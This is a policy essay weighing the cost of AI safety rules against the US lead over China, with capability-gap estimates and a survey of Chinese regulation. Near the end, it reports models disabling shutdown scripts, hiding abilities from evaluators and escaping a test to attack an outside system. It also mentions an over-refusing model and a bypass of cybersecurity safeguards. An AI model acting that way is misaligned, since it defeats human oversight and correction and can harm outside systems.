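Rohit Krishnan argues in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that any safety rule will slow research. He agrees with most of Scott Alexander's points but thinks no organisation can separate safety compliance from the rest of its work. Compliance adds "coordination friction" that slows each round of work. For example, about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department. That is 2.5 percent of the workforce, but Krishnan argues that the department's strain on the business is far greater than its share of employees.

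Alexander's tenfold correction already covers some of this friction, though Krishnan does not mention that. But Alexander counts the friction as a share of training costs, which treats complexity and delay as if they only made each model slightly smaller. If they slow the research itself, the loss accumulates. A developer whose research runs 2 percent slower loses about a week every year (365 × 0.02 ≈ 7 days), or three weeks over three years. At 10 percent slower, it loses more than a month every year.

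This second kind of loss probably matters more. Kaplan attributes Anthropic's training efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms, and that progress depends heavily on researchers' time. Anyone arguing that safety rules endanger the US lead should try to show that the rules take up this time.

Krishnan's evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because much of a legal department's work, such as negotiating contracts and defending lawsuits, has nothing to do with safety rules. He doesn't estimate how fast Facebook would move without its legal department, and he grants that the company presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth the strain. His claim that a budget share understates the burden is better supported, but we don't know by how much.

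How much a safety rule slows a developer down probably depends on whose time it takes. A small policy team can write most of a safety framework, but outside testers will have questions that only the people who built the model can answer. Audits and pre-release access should therefore slow developers down more than publication requirements do, even if all three cost the same.

Krishnan also wonders whether the gifted 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire would be interested in more compliance. A commenter who knows many AI researchers replied that nearly all of them want to build advanced AI with some care, and that many have ended up at Anthropic. Both are impressions, offered without data on hiring.

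Krishnan still worries that rules expand once they exist, as financial rules did after 2008 and aviation rules did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Alexander counters that a small rule now could prevent a much harsher one after an accident. Regulation can also get faster. According to Abiri, the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months after another in 2012. Still, ten months would be an enormous delay for a frontier model.

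Alexander and Krishnan disagree less than their titles suggest. Alexander accepts that some AI rules could do real damage, such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Several of the laws Krishnan complains about also have little to do with catastrophic risk, and cover deepfakes, chatbots and bias. He writes that most current proposals don't yet seem likely to make the United States "the Brussels of AI".

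### What a 45-day access rule would do

The same rule can delay one release by weeks and another not at all. Suppose a law gives government testers access to a model for 45 days before release, a period legislators have proposed. If the model is ready for testing on day 0, testers get access on day *s*, and the developer would otherwise have released it on day *T*, the law delays the release by *s* + 45 − *T* days, or zero if that is negative.

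| Case | Access starts (*s*) | Release without the rule (*T*) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests take 60 days, and the government tests alongside | Day 0 | Day 60 | None |
| The developer's own tests take 30 days, and the government tests alongside | Day 0 | Day 30 | 15 days |
| The government starts only when the developer has finished | Day 30 | Day 30 | 45 days |
| The developer changes the model on day 20, and the 45 days start again | Day 20 | Day 30 | 35 days |

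A legislator can therefore remove much of the delay by drafting the law carefully. The law could let the 45 days begin with a nearly finished version and restart them only after a change that makes the model more dangerous. If testers must have the exact version that the public will get, developers have a reason to stop improving it early, or to put off a useful safety fix to avoid restarting the 45 days. However, testers who get a nearly finished version may miss a danger that appears only in the final one.

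While testers examine a model, its developer can use it internally and train the next one, so even a full 45-day delay in release delays research by less than 45 days. Wilson notes that American security agencies can also get a model through partnerships before the public does, so the wait need not hold up military use. The US lead would shrink by 45 days in comparisons of publicly available models, although the developer's own abilities would have hardly changed.

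A release delay can slow research indirectly. The company loses some income that would have paid for chips, hears from users later, and may need its best engineers to answer testers' questions. But if the rule delays every model by 45 days, the whole release schedule moves back by 45 days, so each model has as long on the market as before and the delay does not grow with each new model. A start-up that needs its first sale to survive would suffer much more than a company with a popular older model.

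### Two delays in the summer of 2026

Some releases have been delayed, though no safety statute caused the delays. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that customers first had to get government clearance. The government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the public launch would follow on July 9, thirteen days after the limited release.

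The White House denied approving anything. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. OpenAI had said the staggered release was not its preferred approach. A voluntary system can evidently delay a product when a company would rather not refuse a government request.

The other case began in June, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a possible way around Fable's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable on July 1, about three weeks after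 the suspension.

A predictable requirement might have burdened both companies less. The law firm King & Spalding describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, but would not require the agency to approve the release. A company could plan for those 21 days and run its own tests during them. The bill would not necessarily stop officials from using export controls as well, in which case the company would face both delays.

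Regulatory uncertainty can also make a product worse. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes a frontier model that refused so many requests that investigators could make little use of it for digital forensics and responding to cyberattacks. The letter warns that customers may turn to Chinese models if they think access to American ones could end suddenly, or if American companies become too cautious because they can't tell what officials want. This is plausible, but the letter does not measure how many customers have switched.

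### What European rules cost companies

Some of the best evidence on what digital rules cost comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Brookings' *The global AI race*, which argues against hasty AI legislation, cites research finding that the law reduced profits by 8 percent. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente reached that figure in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) by comparing companies more and less exposed to the law. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in Europe and the United States before and after the law took effect, and found that European technology firms attracted less investment than they otherwise would have.

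These comparisons are much better evidence than the fact that Europe has strict laws and few large AI companies. According to Abiri, the legal scholar Anu Bradford attributes most of Europe's shortage of such companies to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. But if firms exposed to a law do worse than similar unexposed firms just after it takes effect, these older problems are unlikely to be the reason.

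The GDPR findings are weak evidence about frontier developers, however. Chen and colleagues found that the losses fell mainly on smaller companies, with no significant effect on the largest technology firms. Brookings likewise writes that compliance costs "tend not to affect big tech firms" but drive out start-ups. A privacy law also covers a company's daily handling of every customer's data, while most rules on catastrophic risk concern a few models and a few decisions each year.

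Compliance can still take a large company a great deal of work. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a year's work for 355 engineers. That is about 0.4 percent of Meta's staff, using Krishnan's figure of 80,000 employees. The same number of engineers would be 7 percent of the staff at a frontier developer with 5,000 people.

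ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes such laws, describes these hours as paperwork, but much of the work was probably engineering. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that makes large platforms change their products, for example by opening messaging services to competitors. SB 53 requires nothing comparable. Meta's hours are better evidence about rules that would require a developer to redesign its models than about rules that require it to publish a plan. A count of hours also excludes losses from delay. ITIF reports that Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure what the act required.

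Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act vary so much that they are hard to use. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one study that put compliance at up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system, and another that put it as high as €400,000 for some types of system. Brookings presents that €400,000 maximum for some systems as a general cost per company. It also gives a projection that the act will reduce AI investment in Europe by 20 percent over five years.

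For a frontier model that cost $1 billion, 17 percent would be $170 million, while €400,000 would be about 0.04 percent. The 17 percent estimate is from 2021, before the EU added duties for general-purpose models to the act. Compliance costs also don't rise in proportion to a model's cost, because documenting a model that cost a thousand times as much doesn't take a thousand times as many people.

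### Can rules make developers faster?

Abiri's claim that good rules can speed up innovation relies partly on the Porter hypothesis. The business scholars Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to find improvements that offset part of the cost of compliance, or more than all of it. The hypothesis combines the claim that rules make companies innovate with the much bolder claim that the innovation leaves them better off than they would have been without the rules.

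The research that Abiri cites gives more support to the first claim. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead to innovation in cleaner technologies. Abiri also cites a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb as confirming that such rules "consistently drive innovation". Even if they do, more innovation does not necessarily make a company faster or more profitable. Small effects on competitiveness weaken both the prediction that safety rules will ruin developers and the promise that they will help win the race.

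An AI safety rule would most directly encourage better testing, monitoring and security, some of which would also improve the product. Krishnan considers a lot of safety work to be ordinary engineering, such as making a model do what the user asked. But the Porter hypothesis, that regulation can prompt innovations that offset its cost, is most plausible when companies have overlooked cheap improvements, and fierce competition already gives frontier developers strong reasons to look for them.

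Security is the most promising exception. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect their model weights, and Alexander argues that better protection would also keep out Chinese spies. Preventing even one theft of a frontier model could easily outweigh a few days of delay. Krishnan replies that companies already have a reason to guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that theft does not seem to be what drives Chinese progress.

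Abiri's other examples of helpful regulation are weaker evidence than they appear. Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" in which firms could test new products under supervision. It cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent, and participants raised 15 percent more funding. But these firms needed authorisation anyway, so the sandbox shows that faster authorisation helps firms, not that requiring authorisation does. IBM reported that data standards cut its processing time for data clearance by more than half, but it adopted them as part of its own governance programme.

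Abiri also cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, as an example of harmful regulation. It raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. In a survey, 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines, a rare case in which we can see what companies gave up. As with GDPR, the damage was worst among small firms, which SB 53 largely exempts.

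### SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Both cover the main companies in the AI race, so they are more relevant than any law on privacy or pollution, but they are also harder to study. Researchers could compare firms that were more and less exposed to GDPR, whereas SB 53 binds every large American frontier developer at once. Chinese developers differ from them in too many ways to serve as a comparison group.

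SB 53's design suggests that its cost is low. According to the California State Senate's summary, it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, so companies avoid the cost they would find hardest to predict. The major developers had already published frameworks, so the law mainly adds the work of updating them, filing reports, and checking that the companies keep their promises.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released flagship models in mid-2026 while SB 53 was in force, and federal officials then held those models up. That makes a long delay from SB 53 unlikely, though the law could still have slowed research slightly. The developers have better evidence in their own records, including when each model was ready, when it went on sale, and how many hours researchers spent on compliance in between. It is reasonable to expect a company that wants an exemption because of China to produce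 those records.

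## How far the United States leads China, and what keeps it ahead

Premise 3 begins with the claim that the US lead is small enough to lose. Judging by the best models on public sale, the lead is fairly small. Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese developers four to eight months behind. But the United States has a much larger lead in computing power, and China is ahead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A safety rule could shorten one of these leads without affecting the others, so a warning about "losing the lead" is hard to assess until we know which lead the speaker means.

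### Six kinds of lead

A country's best model is not always available to the public, so comparing only public models can understate its lead. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, and GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 21 percent. The US lead on this test was nearly twice as large with the restricted model as with the public one. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards before testing, so ordinary customers would get less out of them.

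China leads in open-weight models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

The United States leads in computing power, and that gap is far wider. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. This comparison may overstate the gap between the two countries' best-equipped developers, because it leaves out richer Chinese companies such as Alibaba. The RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025)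 argued that total compute is the advantage to watch, because it determines how widely a country can use AI.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. The House Homeland Security Committee found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. But price comparisons can exaggerate the Chinese advantage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported that Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, were priced up to 17 times lower than similar American ones, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CAISI (2026) instead compared what two models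 of similar ability cost on tasks both had solved, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the test. A safety rule that raised American training costs by one or two percent would hardly change either comparison.

Public evidence on military use of AI is limited. Huxiu reports that CNAS judged Chinese models good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but found that their energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment. A country with slightly worse models could still lead in military use if its armed forces adopted them faster.

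### The gap in months

The gap in months is the time since an American company first released a model as good as the best Chinese one. Epoch AI estimates it by combining many test scores into one index, much as Ho and colleagues did. It found that American developers had built every model at the frontier of this index since 2023. The scores have a margin of error, which makes the gap in months uncertain too. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 145, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147. But the plausible ranges are 141 to 147 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 144 to 149 for o3, so the two could be equally good or o3 could be clearly better.

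CAISI measures models' abilities with a method borrowed from school testing. It assumes that a model with ability *θ* has a 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)) chance of solving a task with difficulty *δ*. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as good (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 7 percent of the time.

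The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also tests models, has estimated the gap for open models in cybersecurity. The table shows its estimate alongside the others.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
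| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, all fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, all fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, cybersecurity only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open models, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

Some of the fall in the estimated US lead, from eight months in April to six in June, may reflect a change in the tests rather than rapid catching up by China. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro included abstract reasoning puzzles, on which it scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. The results for GLM-5.2 included no such puzzles.

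A gap in cybersecurity can also close suddenly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) covered a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 real software flaws, the best models gained full control of the target about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did.

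Two months later, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that nobody should still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The developer's report is less reliable than a government test, but a five-month gap is well within UK AISI's range.

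### Why the estimates disagree

A test that is too easy makes Chinese models look as capable as American ones. CAISI found that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on problems from a Princeton mathematics contest, but on a set of difficult hacking challenges DeepSeek scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent.

Developers can make their models look better by choosing which results to publish. On the tests that DeepSeek selected, its V4 Pro looked about two months behind the US frontier. CAISI, which committed to its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private, found a gap of eight months. Some readers will suspect CAISI of bias because it is an American agency, but it checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 were similarly flattering. The model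 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

Models may also do well on a familiar test and worse on new problems of the same kind. Leech raises this possibility about Chinese models in particular, citing Yi, from the company 01, whose score fell on fresh data. American models were presumably trained on many test questions too, so private tests compare the two countries more fairly.

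Gaps in percent are harder to interpret than gaps in months. According to the 2025 Stanford report that Abiri cites, the gap fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Bloomberg Intelligence later put it at an average of 10 to 15 percent over a year, then at a record low of 6 percent in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). If these figures all used the same scale, the US lead would have grown several times over after early 2025 and then nearly vanished, which none of the estimates in months support.

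The percentage can also depend on where the scale starts. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 800 is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would be 20 percent, though the models would be just as far apart in ability. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) cites a more recent Stanford report among those finding that China appears to be erasing the US lead this year. That fairly describes the trend on some measures, but it is much too strong for the private tests.

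All of these estimates leave out models that companies have not released. If an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, its lead is up to three months longer than release dates indicate, provided that Chinese developers release theirs at once. The most reasonable estimate of the American lead in broad ability in mid-2026 is probably six to eight months between released models, with a smaller gap in cybersecurity and a larger one if we count restricted models.

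### Chips, money and people

American developers are ahead mainly because they have more chips. AI companies use compute to train models, answer customers' requests and run experiments, and experiments take up most of it, according to Epoch AI. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute needs about 15 months to reach the rival's present level (12 × ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 15). The measured gap between American and Chinese developers is about half that, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in some other way.

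Chinese companies have invented some important techniques, but Epoch AI doubts that they have an overall advantage in invention. Testing new ideas takes compute, which American companies have more of, and American companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, roughly twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there, so immigration policy probably also affects the American lead.

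Published research helps followers catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's first. But American companies can learn from Chinese papers and open-weight models just as easily. And even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it.

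Chinese developers have much less money too. CAISI notes that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly a hundred times that on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, by You's estimate. Investors still valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that state investment funds and subsidised compute help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. But more money won't close the gap if export controls limit what it can buy. Epoch AI expects American data centres now under construction, some of which will hold millions of chips, to widen the gap in the near term. That assumes their owners can get enough electricity to run them.

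### Copying from American models

Chinese developers can save compute by distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has made the same accusation against Moonshot, The Decoder reports. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models.

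Distillation doesn't take much data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Epoch AI writes that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But the copy is usually worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, and an American company can prevent a lot of it by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers.

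Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation narrows the tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If it narrows the gap threefold, distillation is worth about seven months to Chinese developers (12 × ln 3 / ln 6 ≈ 7). The remaining gap would leave them about eight months behind, which is what CAISI measured in April. The match is partly luck, because a twofold narrowing would leave them 11 months behind and a fivefold narrowing would leave them 5. But distillation is a plausible explanation of how developers with so much less compute have stayed so close.

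Stolen weights would help a rival even more. A thief who copied the weights of the best American model would have that model at once, without the training costs. This could erase a lead of eight months, or about 240 days. A security rule that delays American developers by four days would therefore save as much of the lead, on average, as it uses up if it lowers the chance of such a theft by about 1.7 percentage points (4 / 240). The thief would still need chips to run the model and would know less than its builders about making the next one, so the loss may be less than the full lead, and the rule would then have to lower the chance of theft a little more.

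A safety rule that requires securing model weights can also protect the US lead. A duty to check the identity of large customers can do the same, because it would make both misuse and distillation harder. Disclosure rules can weaken the lead unless they allow redactions, as SB 53 does.

### Chip controls in the defence bill

Export controls are Washington's main tool for preserving its compute advantage, but they have been looser than the rhetoric about winning the AI race suggests. The government still allows Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 chips to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

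The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that, as of December 9, Congress was on track to pass tighter export controls within days as part of the annual defence bill. The House's final version includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months, and the package also targets sales of chipmaking equipment. A year earlier, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a similar measure from the defence bill.

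Chinese companies can also get around a ban by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. US prosecutors are investigating whether the Singapore company Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, which the company denies. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In *Nvidia*, Stuttaford (2026) welcomed the government's move to limit both chip diversion and Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, but said Beijing might retaliate.

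### How safety rules compare

The same arithmetic that converted a 2 percent loss of compute into about four days can also compare safety rules with other factors that affect the lead. The table again assumes a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, and its last row assumes that distillation saves Chinese developers two-thirds of the compute they would otherwise need.

| Change | Effect on the US lead |
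|---|---|
| A safety rule takes 2 percent of American developers' compute | 4 days shorter |
| A safety rule slows American research by 2 percent for a year | 7 days shorter |
| A 45-day government test delays every American release in full | 45 days shorter, in released models only |
| Chinese developers double their compute | About 140 days shorter |
| Chinese developers can no longer distil American models | About 220 days longer |

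Doubling China's compute would shorten the lead about 35 times as much as the 2 percent loss (ln 2 / ln 1.02 ≈ 35). This ratio doesn't depend on how fast algorithms improve, which is the most uncertain number in the calculation. Anyone who opposes a light safety rule because of China should therefore care far more about chip sales and fraudulent accounts than about the rule.

That argument doesn't justify heavy rules. If a rule slowed American research by 10 percent, the United States would lose about 110 days over three years, which is close to the effect of doubling China's compute. Even a 45-day delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. A country can tighten its chip controls and also avoid needless delays at home.

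### Will the lead last?

Abiri thinks AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last. Defenders of export controls think the United States can keep its advantage in compute, as Anthropic argues in a 2026 paper on scenarios for 2028. Chinese developers have matched individual American advances within 4 to 14 months, as Abiri's view implies, but the United States has stayed ahead since 2023 by producing new ones. Chinese models did not match American ones on Epoch AI's index in 2025, although RAND's commentary predicted that spring that they probably would.

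Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because export controls and a shortage of good domestic chips hold Chinese developers back. Tang Jie, whom the essay identifies as the chief executive of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The longer run is much harder to predict. China may learn to make enough good chips of its own, which would remove the main American advantage. But AI could also speed up research most for the companies with the most compute, which would enlarge that advantage.

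For safety rules, the current size of the American lead matters less than how it would change if American developers slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this point in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, and divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. mtslive argues in *America First* that if Chinese models borrow heavily from American ones, slowing American developers would probably slow Chinese developers too.

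Suppose rules slow American progress by 10 percent for a year. If Chinese progress does not depend on American models, the lead shrinks by about 36 days. If half of it depends on them and slows in proportion, Chinese progress slows by 5 percent and the lead shrinks by about 18 days. In practice, Chinese developers would slow down later than American ones, because they could keep learning for a while from models already on sale. Stopping distillation would lengthen the lead, but it would also make Chinese progress less dependent on American models, so a slowdown in the United States would then shorten the lead by more than it would now.

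## What China requires of its own developers

Premise 3 also holds that China will not put a similar burden on its own developers. Chinese developers have to satisfy more binding AI rules than American developers do, so Trump's stronger claim in November, that China places no such limits on its companies, is wrong. But most of those rules concern model outputs and data handling. For catastrophic risk, Beijing relies mainly on official guidance and companies' own policies, so a large American developer under SB 53 probably has stricter legal duties than a Chinese one.

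### Getting a model approved

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations among China's AI rules and calls them the most burdensome in the world (*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026). The most important is the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which covers models that the public uses.

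A developer must register such a model with the government and test it before release. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of them. The developer must also screen its training data in a similar way. These requirements delayed releases at first. Some companies waited several months for a decision, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

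American officials have asked for much less. In May 2026 Trump cancelled an executive order that would have set up voluntary government testing 90 days before a model's release, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China. The order he signed two weeks later cut the period to 30 days.

A pass mark of 90 percent suits political content much better than weapons. On a test of 2,000 questions, a model could give 200 wrong answers and still pass. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) suggests that officials might tolerate this because a chatbot answers one user at a time, so an occasional wrong answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen threatens the party far less than a viral post does.

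An attacker might need only one useful answer about a biological weapon, and can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of getting a useful answer, 20 attempts would produce at least one about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). A test of this kind would have to be much stricter to reduce catastrophic risk, and would probably cost more.

### Duties after release

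Since September 2025, companies have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by the labelling rules and new rules for particular sectors. The main enforcer is China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules.

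CAC teams also audit how models respond to politically sensitive questions. Since January 2023, China has required deepfake services to register users under their real names. In 2025 the government planned a digital ID that would give companies less access to their users' information and the state more.

Two other duties have closer American parallels. China has binding requirements for incident reporting, which Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits with making Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some measures. Under a recent opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a generative AI program is liable for harm only if it is at fault (Yablonskaya, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, 2026). According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative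 to that of users. This is close in principle to the duty of care in Blackburn's draft bill.

### Guidance on catastrophic risk

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The New York Times that what American and Chinese companies have to test for "is quite different" (*Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*). SB 53 is about catastrophes, while China's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

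The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces Chinese officials' concern about losing control of AI to a safety framework from September 2024. The framework's drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. A second version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes from TC260, a technical standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. It contains reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test and attacked a real outside system. The last sounds a lot like the Hugging Face attack. The committee wants AI to remain under human control at all times and calls for research into agreed rules on catastrophic risk. It also makes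 innovation the first priority.

This framework seems to be guidance rather than compulsory law, although Mills's article treats it as mandatory. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng accepted that description in a Chinese television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), and added that regulators can use the framework to judge companies. The distinction may matter less in China than in the United States, because a company that needs the regulator's approval for its next model has a good reason to follow the regulator's advice.

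In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, the nearest thing to a binding rule on loss of control that year. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The duty to improve is hard to enforce unless someone decides how much improvement is enough.

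China may impose further requirements on its developers. In July the authorities started building a benchmark for testing model safety, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), though the concerns it addresses include ordinary ones such as data leaks and false answers. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026), a digest of news reports, describes planned standards and legislation that would cover AI systems from development onwards, but officials have given no timetable.

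| Measure | Legal status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing before public release (2023) | Binding | Political and social content, training data |
| Labels on AI output (2025) | Binding | Telling AI-made content from other content |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Official guidelines, worded as requirements | Improper or uncontrolled behaviour by agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | A wide range of risks, including catastrophic ones |
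| Standards covering development and deployment | In preparation | Safety throughout a system's life, including loss of control |

### Small, fast and flexible rules

When the generative AI regulation took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind American ones, and the gap looked likely to grow. Chinese developers have since narrowed it, and most estimates now put it at several months. Sheehan attributes this partly to talent and the engineering resources of companies such as Alibaba, and partly to the way Beijing regulates.

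Chinese officials describe their method as *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". They issued a series of narrow regulations and reused what worked, rather than passing one comprehensive law as the European Union did. For example, the registry they created for recommendation algorithms in 2022 became the basis of the one for generative AI. They also left many details to technical standards, which companies and researchers help write and which are easier to change than a law.

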